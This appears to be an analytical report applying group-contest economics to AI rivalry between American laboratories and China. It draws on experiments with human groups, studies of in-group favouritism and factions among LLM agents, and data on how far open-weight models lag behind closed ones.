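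| Model | Measure | Repeated play | Group competition | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | All moves | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 | First moves | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Phi4 | All moves | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Phi4 | First moves | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Cogito | All moves | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Cogito | First moves | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The figures are the share of moves on which agents cooperated. For Qwen3 and Phi4, cooperation was highest in the combined tournaments, and Tonini and Galke conclude that pressure from a competing group encourages cooperation within a team. But competition alone did not raise cooperation in either model. Teammates never met in the competition-only tournaments, so those figures measure only how agents treated their rivals and cannot show whether teams became more cohesive.

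The combined tournaments added matches between teammates, which made up 6 of the 15 matches. If all matches were equally long and agents treated rivals exactly as they did under group competition alone, Phi4 would have to cooperate with teammates on 88% of moves to reach its overall cooperation rate of 43%, and Qwen3 would have to do so on about 46% of moves to reach 32%. Both models did cooperate more with teammates than with rivals, and the gap was largest for Phi4.

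The instructions alone could explain such a gap. Under the prompt's scoring, two teammates earn a combined 6 points if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does. An agent that values the group score should therefore cooperate with a teammate even if there is no other team. To isolate the effect of rivalry, the experiment would need a version in which agents have teammates and a group score but no opposing team.

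The first moves are more interesting, because agents did not yet know whether they faced a teammate or a rival. Qwen3 and Phi4 also cooperated more on these moves in the combined tournaments. But agents in those tournaments had a two in five chance of meeting a teammate, which gave them some reason to cooperate with an unknown opponent. Cogito cooperated most when it met only rivals, but it may not have understood the game, since it did worse than the other models on questions about the rules and the state of play.

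More recent research suggests that agents learn favouritism by example. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, placed agents in two groups with arbitrary names and had them share points over ten rounds. Favouritism was how many more points, out of ten, an agent gave to a member of its own group than to an outsider. In the models that responded to names, a group name alone typically produced favouritism of about 6 points when agents had nothing to lose by giving, and about 2 when they could keep the points for themselves.

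The group's history then mattered more. In 11 of 15 OpenAI models it added roughly 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism, and the effect extended to strangers with the same group name. Chen also gave the agents false histories. When these showed the group treating everyone equally, favouritism almost disappeared, and when they showed the group favouring outsiders, the agents did so too. This resembles the punishment experiment, in which students acted on what they expected from other members. A rivalry might therefore increase favouritism among agents indirectly, by filling their records with examples of members helping each other.

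Some of the newest models did not develop favouritism on their own. After ordinary play, GPT-6 Astra split its points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 also split theirs almost evenly. Astra responded strongly to a false history in which the groups had favoured themselves, so its even splits depended on what it had seen. Tonini and Galke's results from three small models are a poor basis for predicting how these newer models will behave.

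Group labels can also divide agents on the same side. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) gave 9 to 25 agents a shared task, such as electing a leader by a three-quarters majority. The agents ran on models from different developers. When they could see each other's model family, they split into factions along those lines, although the task did not reward this. Factions formed in all 24 experiments with visible labels and in none of the 12 without. The agents split by label even when the researchers had shuffled the labels or replaced them with colours.

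Labelled groups took 30% more rounds on average to reach a decision, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. This is a practical problem for any coalition that combines agents from several laboratories. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding the labels from the agents. Neither this experiment nor Chen's gave groups a prize to compete for, so a common opponent might still unite such factions or make them more suspicious of one another.

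### Where to expect the effect

Among AI coalitions, rivalry is most likely to increase cohesion in teams whose members work together regularly, can see what their colleagues contribute and believe that these contributions help the team win. A laboratory's staff fit this description better than a national bloc does, but the rival they think about most may be another laboratory in the same country. Competition between OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, could make each company more cohesive while making the American side less so.

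The companies that warn each other about model copying through the Frontier Model Forum face a common foreign opponent. But they would have reason to cooperate even without any new loyalty to each other, because each loses sales to the copies.

A foreign crisis sometimes briefly raises public support for the national leader, which political scientists call a rally-round-the-flag effect. But people can approve of a leader without giving anything up, so this support does not show that citizens, parties or companies will sacrifice more for the common effort. A threat can also divide a country if people disagree about how serious it is or who should pay. Researchers could test the effect of the race framing by describing AI policy to some people as a race with China and to others without mentioning a rival. They could then ask both groups how much tax they would pay for the policy and which safety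 rules they would give up.

In 2026, while competing with China, the US government blacklisted Anthropic and restricted chip shipments to its ally Singapore. These measures give little reason to expect unity, but they do not prove that rivalry has no unifying effect, because they might have been harsher without a common rival. Rivalry could even have contributed to them. If governments behave like the students who punished free riders more when they had an opponent, rivalry may lead them to discipline allies they consider unreliable, which may or may not make those allies more cooperative.

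Cohesion is easiest to predict in teams of agents, because their developers largely control what causes it. Agents will probably cooperate with their teammates if their training or instructions make them value the team's score, whether or not another team exists. Without such a reward, their cooperation is likely to depend more on what they have seen their group do than on the presence of an opponent.

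## Would cohesion gained through rivalry raise spending on the conflict?

Free riding keeps spending down in a group contest, so a coalition whose members grow more loyal to one another should spend more fighting its rival. If the members also want to hurt the rival, the two sides' combined spending can equal the full value of the prize. But loyal members may also stop fighting among themselves over what they win. In the running example, this saves more than the two sides add in spending against each other, unless the loyalty comes with considerable spite. In experiments, people who are generous to their group tend to spend more on its behalf, although much of the overspending probably has other causes.

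### Adding loyalty and spite to the baseline

Besides its own expected winnings, a member with cohesion α counts a fraction α of what each ally gains, and a member with spite σ counts a fraction σ of what each rival loses. The n − 1 allies and the n rivals all have the same stake as the member, V/n. The member therefore stops adding effort when

(V/n) · [1 + α(n − 1) + σn] · Y / (X + Y)² = 1

If members of both sides have the same α and σ, the sides spend equal amounts, and their total spending is

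(V/2) · [(1 + α(n − 1))/n + σ]

| Cohesion (α) | Spite (σ) | Total spending (V = 90, n = 3) | Expected net gain per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 | 37.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 0 | 45 | 22.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 67.5 | 11.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 90 | 0 |

The last column excludes the satisfaction members take in an ally's success or a rival's defeat. Full cohesion makes each side act like the single player in the baseline, so spending triples to 45. If σ = 1 as well, the sides spend the whole prize. OpenAI Five's heroes had these weights at the end of training, but their battles used up nothing of value outside the game.

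Raising spite (σ) by 0.1 adds 4.5 to total spending, while raising loyalty (α) by the same amount adds 3, because each member has three rivals and only two allies.

Each side nevertheless does better with cohesion, whatever the other does. A cohesive side has the advantage over a divided rival, as in the example of a united China facing divided American laboratories. The divided side can then raise its expected gain from 16.9 to 22.5 by becoming cohesive too. But both sides do worse when both are cohesive than when neither is. A leader who promotes national unity against a rival could therefore be acting in the nation's interest while making the conflict more wasteful for everyone.

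### Which preferences would survive selection?

The formula does not explain where α and σ come from. They may persist because they help the players who have them succeed. Konrad and Morath (2011) examine this possibility in *Evolutionarily Stable In-group Favoritism and Out-group Spite in Intergroup Conflict*, using a population of 2n players randomly divided into two groups that play the baseline contest.

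The test of stability comes from the economist Mark Schaffer. A strategy is stable if, when everyone else follows it, a single player who does something different cannot earn more than the others' average. In a small population, a player can beat that average either by earning more or by making the others earn less.

Extra effort changes a mutant's standing in several ways. The mutant pays for the effort, which sets it back. Its group becomes more likely to win, which helps the mutant but helps its allies just as much, and they have paid nothing extra. The rival group becomes less likely to win, which lowers the average that the mutant has to beat. Konrad and Morath find that these effects balance when each player spends

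V / [2n(2n − 1)]

In the running example this is 3 per member, compared with 2.5 in the baseline, so total spending is 18 instead of 15.

The second part of their model lets players inherit preferences rather than fixed amounts of effort. Each player has its own α and σ and chooses the effort that suits them. Players cannot see one another's preferences, so each assumes that everyone else has the same ones. The stable pairs are those with no negative weights that satisfy

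α = 1 / [(2n − 1)(n − 1)] − [n / (n − 1)] · σ

With three members on each side, this becomes α = 0.1 − 1.5σ. A population is stable with α = 0.1 and no spite, or with σ = 0.067 and no altruism. The formula for total spending gives 18 in both cases.

Altruism and spite affect a player's success only by raising effort, so a player with more of one needs less of the other to reach the stable level of effort. A mutant with both α = 0.1 and σ = 0.067 would spend too much and fall behind. The model therefore gives no reason to expect more loyal people to be more hostile. It also doesn't require allies to be relatives or successful groups to replace unsuccessful ones, and Konrad and Morath point out that reshuffling the groups after every contest would change nothing.

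The effect is small, however. Stable spending exceeds the baseline by 20% in groups of three and by 14% in groups of four, and the difference disappears as groups grow. Laboratory groups of four have spent several times the equilibrium amount, so this kind of selection could account for only a small part of their excess spending.

Altruism is more fragile when allies can see it, because they may respond by doing less. Cheikbossian (2021), in *Evolutionarily stable in-group altruism in intergroup conflict over (local) public goods*, studies groups of two whose members know each other's preferences. The outcome depends on how well one member's effort replaces the other's, which he measures with ρ. At ρ = 1, the efforts add up. As ρ falls, each member's effort becomes more useful when the other also works, with the weakest-link rule as the extreme case.

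When two groups compete, his general result reduces to a stable altruism of

−ρ / (2 − ρ)

The stable level of altruism is positive only if ρ is below zero. At ρ = −1, a member gives its partner's payoff a third of the weight of its own, and everyone spends a third more than selfish players would. As the contest approaches the weakest-link rule, stable altruism approaches 1. Between ρ = 0 and about 0.76, members evolve to be spiteful towards their own partners, and above 0.76 no preference is stable. These results concern small mutations only. Altruism is easier to sustain when more groups compete, and with three groups it is stable for any ρ below about 0.57.

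Konrad and Morath find that a little altruism can survive when efforts add up. Cheikbossian finds that it cannot, mainly because he assumes that partners can see who is altruistic and exploit them. AI laboratories and governments can see a good deal of what their allies are willing to do, so his assumption is more realistic for them. His result suggests that loyalty would last longer in work such as guarding models or inspecting ports, where one ally's lapse undoes the others' efforts, than in paying into a common fund. He also warns that the altruism that helps a group succeed makes the conflict "more severe and potentially more destructive".

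Like the theory of super-additive cooperation, these models apply more to developers who copy their most successful agents than to firms and governments. If a developer ranks the agents against one another, an agent can advance by lowering the others' scores, as in Schaffer's test. Konrad and Morath's result implies that this ranking would increase conflict spending even if nobody rewarded the agents for loyalty or hostility.

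### When the winners fight over the prize

The calculations so far assume that the winning side divides its prize peacefully. If its members would otherwise fight over the prize, cohesion could reduce total waste by preventing that fight, which is the strongest reply to the claim that cohesion is wasteful. Bhattacharya and Rampal, in *Contests Within and Between Groups*, trace models with this second contest among the winners back to work by Eliakim Katz and Julia Tokatlidu in 1996.

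Suppose the three winners in the running example compete individually for the entire 90 under Tullock's formula. Each spends 20, for a total of 60. Each has a one in three chance of taking the prize. That chance is worth 30, so after subtracting the 20 spent, victory over the other side is worth only 10 to each member. With a stake of 10 instead of 30, the members have little reason to fight the other side, and the two sides spend only 5 on the contest between them. Total spending across both contests is 65.

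Fully cohesive members have no reason to take the prize from one another, so they spend nothing inside the group. But victory is now worth the full 90 to each of them, so the two sides together spend 45 on the conflict between them. Cohesion has reduced total waste from 65 to 45 but increased spending on that conflict ninefold.

Partial cohesion works in the same way. A member with cohesion α counts a fraction α of its allies' losses as its own. Spending inside the winning side falls to 60(1 − α), while spending between the sides rises to 5(1 + 2α)². The total falls as α rises, with most of the reduction coming at low values of α.

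| Members of both sides | Spending inside the winning side | Spending between the sides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cohesion | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| Half cohesion (α = 0.5) | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Full cohesion (α = 1) | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Full cohesion with spite (σ = 4/9) | 0 | 65 | 65 |
| No cohesion, but an agreement to share equally | 0 | 15 | 15 |

Spite can cancel the saving from cohesion. With full cohesion the sides spend 45(1 + σ), which exceeds the 65 they spend when divided and without spite once σ is greater than 4/9. This threshold applies if rivalry creates the spite along with the loyalty. If members already felt the same spite while they were divided, they would have spent more then, and cohesion would save resources until σ reached 2/3.

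The total also doesn't show who bears the losses. When allies spend money fighting each other, their own side loses it, whereas a conflict between states can harm people who belong to neither. Someone who worries mainly about conflict between the United States and China might reasonably prefer the divided blocs, even though they waste more.

The ninefold increase depends on when the members of each side compete with one another. They might compete before the conflict between the sides, for the right to the whole prize if their side wins. The member who gains that right on each side then has a stake of 90 and spends 22.5 against the other side, leaving an expected profit of 22.5. The three members of a side together spend 15 competing for that profit. Total spending is 75, with 30 spent within the two sides and 45 between them. Cohesion would remove the 30 and leave the 45 unchanged. This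 order may fit American laboratories better, because they already compete for customers and staff before it is known whether the United States will stay ahead of China.

Bhattacharya and Rampal study a milder version, in which members who lose the first contest still receive a smaller reward if their group wins the second. They also give one group an advantage in the second contest. In theory, the groups still spend equal amounts against each other, but members of the favoured group compete harder among themselves because they are more likely to enjoy what they win. Participants in their experiment did the same. An American lead over China could similarly sharpen competition between American companies.

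In the same experiment, the losers of the internal contest contributed less to the group than the winners did, but they bore a larger share of its effort than the theory predicted, so they did not hold back out of resentment. Bhattacharya and Rampal compare this to American party primaries, citing a survey in which 55% of Bernie Sanders' supporters in 2016 intended to vote for Hillary Clinton, who had defeated him.

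An agreement to divide the prize equally wastes less than cohesion does, provided that members keep to it, with total spending of only 15. The agreement ends the internal fight without making members care about one another, so they continue to free ride in the contest with the other side.

### Do more cohesive groups spend more in experiments?

Letting members punish one another has produced some of the highest spending in group contests. *Revenge or collusion?* (Yu and Zheng, 2025) reports that spending more than doubled when Abbink and colleagues introduced punishment within groups.

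The highest level of spending, nine times the equilibrium amount, is too large for cohesion alone to explain. In groups of four, the formula for total spending gives 1 + 3α + 4σ times the equilibrium amount, so full cohesion (α = 1) can only quadruple it. Reaching nine times would also require σ = 1.25, meaning that members cared more about a rival's loss than about their own gain. A simpler explanation is that members contribute to avoid being punished for holding back, whatever they feel about their allies or rivals.

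People also adjust to what their allies contribute. In *Conditional cooperation in group contests*, Kiss, Rosa-Garcia and Zhukova (2020) had 14 groups of four in Valencia compete over 20 rounds, each against the same rival. In each round, every member received 1,000 tokens to keep or spend, and the winning group shared a prize of 4,000 equally. Members then learned the total each group had spent.

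Of the members who had spent less than their group's average, 47% spent more in the next round and 24% spent less. Of those who had spent more than average, 45% cut back and 35% spent more. Some movement towards the average would occur by chance, because an unusually low or high contribution is often followed by a more typical one. This movement also did not necessarily raise the group's total. Among below-average members, those who cut back made larger changes than those who spent more.

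The exception was in groups that lost after being outspent. In those groups, 57% of the members who had contributed more than average raised their contributions, as did 54% of those who had contributed less. Among above-average members whose group had outspent its rival and lost by bad luck, only 16% spent more. Being outspent seems to have mattered more to these members than losing did. Two groups that react this way could keep raising their spending in response to each other, even without becoming more loyal.

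*An experiment on individual ‘parochial altruism’* (Corr, Hargreaves Heap and colleagues, 2015) reports a more direct test of whether cooperative people fight harder. Participants first played a prisoner's dilemma, which separated the cooperative from the selfish. When they then played a contest between groups of four, the cooperative participants contributed more. Corr and colleagues argue that this does not show hostility to outsiders, because cooperative people contribute to shared projects of many kinds.

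The psychologist Carsten De Dreu separated loyalty from hostility by offering participants two funds. Both benefited their own group, but one also harmed the other group. Cooperative people gave more than selfish people to the harmless fund, but not to the harmful one. The formula assumes that fighting is the only way to help an ally. This experiment suggests that loyalty raises conflict spending much less when there is another way. AI laboratories that are loyal to one another might share safety research instead of spending more against a foreign competitor.

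Corr and colleagues' own experiment also suggests that people can be loyal to their group without being hostile to outsiders. Participants contributed 40% of their money to a joint project with a member of their own group and 26% to one with an outsider. Participants without groups also contributed 26%. Group membership therefore appears to have increased generosity to insiders without reducing it to outsiders, although the division was artificial and only 48 of the 110 participants had groups. An individual's generosity to insiders also did not predict how much he or she favoured them over outsiders.

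Yu and Zheng's experiment gives another reason not to attribute all overspending to loyalty, because people competing alone also overspent. They recruited 360 college students and had teams of four compete against single opponents for 20 rounds. Each member of a winning team received 100 points, as did a winning individual, so the equilibrium was 25 tokens for each side. In the basic version, the teams spent an average of 56.5 tokens and the individuals 50.8.

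If the team members had been fully cohesive and everyone had otherwise followed the theory, the teams would have spent 64 and their individual opponents 16. The teams spent close to 64, but the individuals spent more than three times their predicted amount. The individuals had no allies to be loyal to, so something else must have driven them, such as a wish to win or a misunderstanding of the odds. The same motives probably affected the teams, though loyalty may also have contributed, since Abbink and colleagues found a larger excess in groups.

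Yu and Zheng ran their experiment mainly to find ways of reducing this waste. In some versions the team's highest spender lost 20 points, and in others its lowest spender gained 20. Further versions applied the penalty or reward to a different member or to the whole team. Averaged over all the versions with penalties, the teams' spending fell to 43.8 and their opponents' to 46.8. With rewards, the averages were 47.5 and 44.1, but the researchers' statistical analysis gave less evidence that rewards worked.

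The most effective penalty applied to a team's highest spender only if the team had spent at least as much as its opponent. Total spending under this penalty was 58% of the level in the basic version, although the effect was only marginally significant after accounting for earlier rounds. When a penalty applied regardless of how much the team had spent, the opponents spent more than they otherwise would have.

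Yu and Zheng argue that the penalties should not change the equilibrium, which would make the reduction psychological. This seems wrong for the conditional penalty. If both sides spend 25, the team's highest spender can escape a loss of 20 by spending one token less, which barely lowers expected winnings. The reduction may therefore show only that people avoid penalties when doing so is easy.

### Would language-model agents overspend?

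Researchers know much less about software agents. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviewed 15 studies that compared language models with people in strategic games and, as of May 2026, found no published comparison that used a Tullock contest.

Teo expects language models to play well-known games much as the theory prescribes, because their training data contain the solutions. If he is right, agents in the running example would spend 15 and waste far less than people do. But in one of the comparisons he cites, a model cooperated in 65% of one-off prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for people. The theory prescribes no cooperation in that game, so the model was further from it than people were.

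If agents are just as cooperative towards their teammates in a contest, they will free ride less, and their spending could approach 45. If agents with no instructions about loyalty spent more than the theory predicts when they played in teams, but not when they played alone, cohesion would be the likely cause.

### Slowing down together while staying ahead of China

American laboratories have been considering cooperation that would reduce their effort. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He wrote that commercial incentives could drive "a race to the bottom".

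In *AI slow down*, Kumari (2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and that companies in democratic countries coordinate their pace, with the coordination eventually becoming global. He doesn't want to stop training models, and he thinks the United States and other democracies must stay ahead of China, which limits how far they can slow down by themselves. Anthropic has made a similar case for keeping the lead, arguing that democracies mainly need to avoid wasting their advantage in computing power.

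In the model's terms, Amodei's second step is a truce inside one bloc. The companies would only need to race each other less intensely, not become loyal to one another. This resembles the agreement to share equally, which had the lowest total spending in the example. But the example separates spending within a side from spending against the other side, while a laboratory's next model serves both purposes. When OpenAI trains a more capable system to win customers from Anthropic, it also extends the American lead. A truce between the two companies would therefore shrink that lead unless they redirected some of the savings towards keeping it.

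How far the United States can safely slow down is disputed. In the basic model, a follower spends more when the leader spends less. If a united American side spends 16.9 and a divided Chinese side spends 5.6, the American side has a 75% chance of winning. If the American side then cuts its spending by a third, the Chinese side's best response is to raise its own to 7.1, and the American chance falls to 61%.

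ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a reason to expect that the United States would lose less of its lead by slowing down. It estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models, published ideas and methods already shown to work. If American laboratories held back new models for six months, Chinese ones would have to wait for the models they learn from, so the gap might hardly change. If the United States instead limited computing power or automated research, it would lose part of its lead, though probably not all of it. The article draws on work by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has set out how the United States might slow down on its own.

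Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, also thinks the United States has enough of a lead to do so, because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. If chances of winning followed Tullock's formula and computing power were the only form of effort, halving American use would lower the American chance from 90% to 82%. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while the United States could not. That would matter a great deal under the best-shot rule, because if three American laboratories each had a third of the country's total, the best of them would have only three times as much as a united China.

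Free riding could also undermine a truce, because every company benefits if the others slow down, and each could gain customers by continuing at full speed. Outside evaluators might help by showing companies whether their competitors are keeping to the agreement. The participants in Valencia responded to what they could infer about their allies' contributions. Companies might likewise match one another's restraint, or abandon it if a competitor does.

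Both governments have objected. Kumari reports that Trump opposed slowing down because the United States could not risk losing its lead, and quotes him saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China objected that the plan would keep it behind. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calling the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Alberto also attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi Jinping, which would carry more weight than a newspaper's commentary if Xi did say it.

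The model offers some support for China's suspicion. Suppose that neither side is cohesive at first and the members of each would fight over any prize they won, so each side expects to gain 12.5. If only the American members then agree to share equally, victory is worth 30 to each of them and still 10 to each Chinese member. The American side's chance of winning rises from 50% to 75%, and the Chinese side's expected gain falls from 12.5 to 5.6. An agreement to share within one bloc can therefore harm the other bloc, even if the members who make it intend only to stop wasting resources on each other.

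This calculation assumes that the American companies remain free to spend more against China. If they slowed their most advanced work instead, China could benefit from a smaller American lead and a lower risk of accidents that would harm both countries. Amodei's plan would slow that work somewhat, but only as far as the United States could without falling behind. Beijing would still have to judge whether the companies were using the truce to make AI safer or to prepare for the next stage of the race.

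## What changes if the prize grows, or if the loser shares in it?

In the running example, the prize stays at 90 whatever the two sides do. AI development, by contrast, creates value, because a data centre or a better training method produces something people can use. When spending enlarges the prize, rivals spend more. They spend less if the loser gets a large enough share, but how much the loser would get in AI is uncertain. In 2026 other developers usually matched the best American models within about two to seven months, but a lead of even a few months might one day be enough to settle the contest.

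### A prize that grows with spending

Treat each side as one player, so that the two together spend 45 on a fixed prize. Now suppose that each unit spent by either side adds g to the prize, where g is between 0 and 1. If S is total spending, the winner receives V + gS, and the first side's expected payoff is

(X/S) · (V + gS) − X = V · X/S − (1 − g) · X

A side that does 60% of the spending creates 60% of the growth and has a 60% chance of winning all of it. On average, it gets back exactly what it added, so each unit of effort costs it 1 − g instead of 1. It stops adding effort when V · Y/S² = 1 − g. Since the sides are equal, total spending is

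V / (2(1 − g))

With g = 0.5, spending doubles to 90 and the prize grows to 135. The sides' joint net gain is 45, as with a fixed prize. Chowdhury and Sheremeta (2010) give the same formula for each side's effort in *A generalized Tullock contest*. Shaffer (2006) found in *War, labor tournaments, and contest payoffs* that net payoffs do not change when the prize is linear in effort, as it is here.

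Spending doubles to 90, but half of it comes back as a larger prize, so the amount that nobody recovers is still 45. The amount that companies invest in AI is therefore a poor measure of conflict spending. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five American companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, but that figure does not show how much of the money would be lost.

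In the linear case, the two sides would do best to agree to spend nothing, because each unit costs 1 and adds only g to the prize. Research is probably different, since the first experiments may be worth far more than they cost. Chung (1996), in *Rent-seeking contest when the prize increases with aggregate efforts*, studied a prize that grows quickly at first and then more slowly. Some spending is then worthwhile for the contestants as a group, but Chung proved that under Tullock's formula with r = 1 they always spend too much. At the level that is best for them jointly, one more unit raises the prize by exactly what it costs. The joint surplus stays the same, but whoever spends the unit has a better chance of winning, so each contestant has a reason to spend more.

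In Chung's example, the prize is twice the square root of total effort. A total of 1 maximizes the surplus, giving a prize of 2 and a surplus of 1. Two rivals spend 2.25 between them, for a prize of 3 and a surplus of 0.75. As the number of rivals grows, total effort approaches 4 and the surplus disappears. When effort has little influence on who wins (r below one half in this example), the contestants instead spend too little, because each bears the full cost of work that mostly benefits the eventual winner.

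These calculations cover only the contestants, but their spending can also benefit outsiders. Chung mentions American airlines, which competed for passengers by offering lavish service when regulators controlled fares and routes. The passengers enjoyed that service. Suppose that in the running example each unit of spending is also worth 0.6 to outsiders. With g = 0.5, outsiders gain 54 and the sides gain 45, for a total of 99, which is more than the 90 available if neither side spent. If the benefit to outsiders were below 0.5 a unit, the spending would be a net loss to the world.

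Free riding also changes the result. When each side's three members decide separately, a member who spends one more unit gets back only a third of its side's share of the resulting growth. Total spending is then V/(2(n − g)), or 18 with g = 0.5, compared with 15 for a fixed prize. The sides' joint net gain rises from 75 to 81, so divided sides keep some of the benefit of a growing prize. United sides lose that benefit to extra spending.

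### What the loser gets

Chowdhury and Sheremeta's model also covers contests in which the loser receives something. If the winner receives W and the loser L, each side spends (W − L)/4, because only the difference between winning and losing is worth fighting over. Suppose the winner still receives the full V and the loser receives a further amount worth λV. Total spending is then

(1 − λ)V / 2

which is 30 when λ is one third. This suits a technology that the loser can copy without taking it away from the winner. If the loser's third comes out of the winner's 90 instead, the winner gets 60 and the loser 30, and total spending falls to 15.

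Losing can also bring harm, such as exposure to a rival's weapons. In that case λ is negative and spending rises.

| Outcome of the contest (each side one player) | Total spending | Joint net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Winner gets 90, loser gets nothing | 45 | 45 |
| Each unit spent adds 0.5 to the prize | 90 | 45 |
| Winner gets 90, loser gets a further 30 | 30 | 90 |
| Winner gets 60, loser gets 30 | 15 | 75 |
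| Loser recovers half of what the winner spent | 40 | 60 |
| Winner gets 90, loser suffers harm of 30 | 60 | 0 |

In the last row, both sides would do just as well if the prize had never existed. With a harm of 45, each side expects to lose 11.25. Each side still competes, because it would be certain to suffer the whole harm if it gave up.

The fifth row uses what Chowdhury and Sheremeta call an input spillover, in which one side's effort benefits the other. They compare it to research in countries that do not protect intellectual property, where firms have a strong incentive to free ride on a rival's work. Distillation, which copies a model from its outputs, has a similar effect. If American laboratories stopped it completely, the example would return to the first row, with more spending and a smaller joint gain. Companies that guard their models would still benefit if they expected to be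 the ones copied.

A technology can have a growing prize and a loser who shares in it. If the loser receives a fraction λ of the enlarged prize and the winner keeps all of it, total spending is

(1 − λ)V / (2(1 − g))

This is less than 45 only if λ is greater than g, meaning that the loser's share is larger than the amount each unit of spending adds to the prize. The fact that AI creates value is therefore not enough to show that rivalry will be mild.

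### Loyalty in productive and destructive contests

Whether the prize grows may also affect how loyal a group's members become. In *The evolutionary stability of in-group altruism in productive and destructive group contests*, Cheikbossian (2021) compares the preferences that would survive selection in contests such as patent races, where effort increases the prize, and in contests such as wars, where effort reduces it. Altruism towards allies is always stronger in destructive contests. In strongly productive ones, members evolve to be spiteful towards their allies, although this is less likely when groups are small or numerous.

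A growing prize has a similar effect in Konrad and Morath's evolutionary model, where a player survives by doing better than the average of the others. With three members on each side and no spite towards rivals, the stable level of cohesion works out as

α = (1 − g) / (10 + 2g)

α is 0.1 for a fixed prize. It falls to about 0.05 when each unit of effort adds 0.5 to the prize and rises to 0.17 when each unit destroys 0.5. If g is above 1, α is negative. On average, the growth that a member creates goes to its own side, and allies who did nothing to create it gain as much as the member does. Unlike a better chance of winning, this growth takes nothing from the rival side, so it improves the member's standing against the average by less, and selection favours weaker loyalty.

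If teams compete for a prize and a developer ranks agents individually and repeatedly copies the best ones, the theory predicts that destructive tasks will encourage cooperation more than productive tasks do.

### How quickly rivals catch up

Most of the evidence on the loser's share concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained network so that anyone can run it. In 2026 Chinese companies made many of the best ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between each major open-weight release and the first day that a publicly available proprietary model had scored as well. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched one that Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. DeepSeek-R1 had been 130 days behind at its release, and Kimi K3 had been 95 days behind.

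Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general index in the first months of 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the lag for Chinese models at six and a half months across dozens of tests and notes that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for AI as China.

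Gaps expressed as percentages are less informative, because they depend on the index used. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg's research arm put the Chinese shortfall at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May. By late November, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on one index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 65 for Anthropic's leading model, a gap of 28%. On another of the firm's indexes, the same two models scored 337 and 368 in early December, a gap of 8%.

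These estimates may also understate the lags. Raschka's method counts only public models, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A LessWrong post, *how far behind are open models*, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. But according to the post, people who run private tests often use outside companies to host the open models, and poor hosting can make those models look worse than they are.

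The loser's share depends on both the length of its lag and how long the capability stays useful. Suppose a new capability is valuable for 24 months and the loser obtains it after six. The loser misses a quarter of its value, so λ is 0.75, and total spending in the example falls to 11.25. If newer models make the capability obsolete within six months, the loser gets it too late to benefit, and spending remains at 45. Last year's model may be good enough for a company that uses AI to answer customers' questions, while an army defending its networks may need this month's.

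Fast followers also limit what the leader can charge. Tom's Hardware's *China’s open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported Mozilla's finding that these models were drastically cheaper to use. Once customers can run a comparable model for little more than the cost of the computers, the leader has to cut its price or offer something better. Part of the prize then passes to customers, which reduces the reward for winning but also means the leader has to keep improving its models to earn much from them.

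Catching up in capability has not brought Chinese companies comparable revenue. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. If that ratio represented the loser's share, λ would be 0.1 and spending would be 40.5, barely below the baseline. The ratio is only a rough guide, because the Chinese companies have less computing power and many give away their best models. Still, the loser's share of the technology appears much larger than its share of the income.

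Followers may also find it harder to keep up. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that the gap could widen to nine months. The United States had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries, and American laboratories had strengthened their defences against distillation. If these measures work, they will reduce the loser's share and intensify the contest.

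### Could a short lead be decisive?

People who think it could be usually worry about what the leader might do before its rival catches up. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, could let a small lead grow, because the side with the best systems would also improve them fastest. A country with a superior hacking tool might do lasting damage before its rival could build a defence. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, as saying that with a lead of only six to nine months, "every month counts". Others fear that if the United States slowed down, an authoritarian government might be first to build a technology more powerful than any before it. They see losing as a harm, which makes λ negative for them.

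The record so far supports the other view. Almost two years after DeepSeek's success in January 2025 persuaded many people that China had caught up, Chinese models were still about six months behind. The American lead, supported by far more computing power, had neither become overwhelming nor disappeared. But people still did much of the research during this period, so the record is weak evidence about what would happen if AI systems took over most of it.

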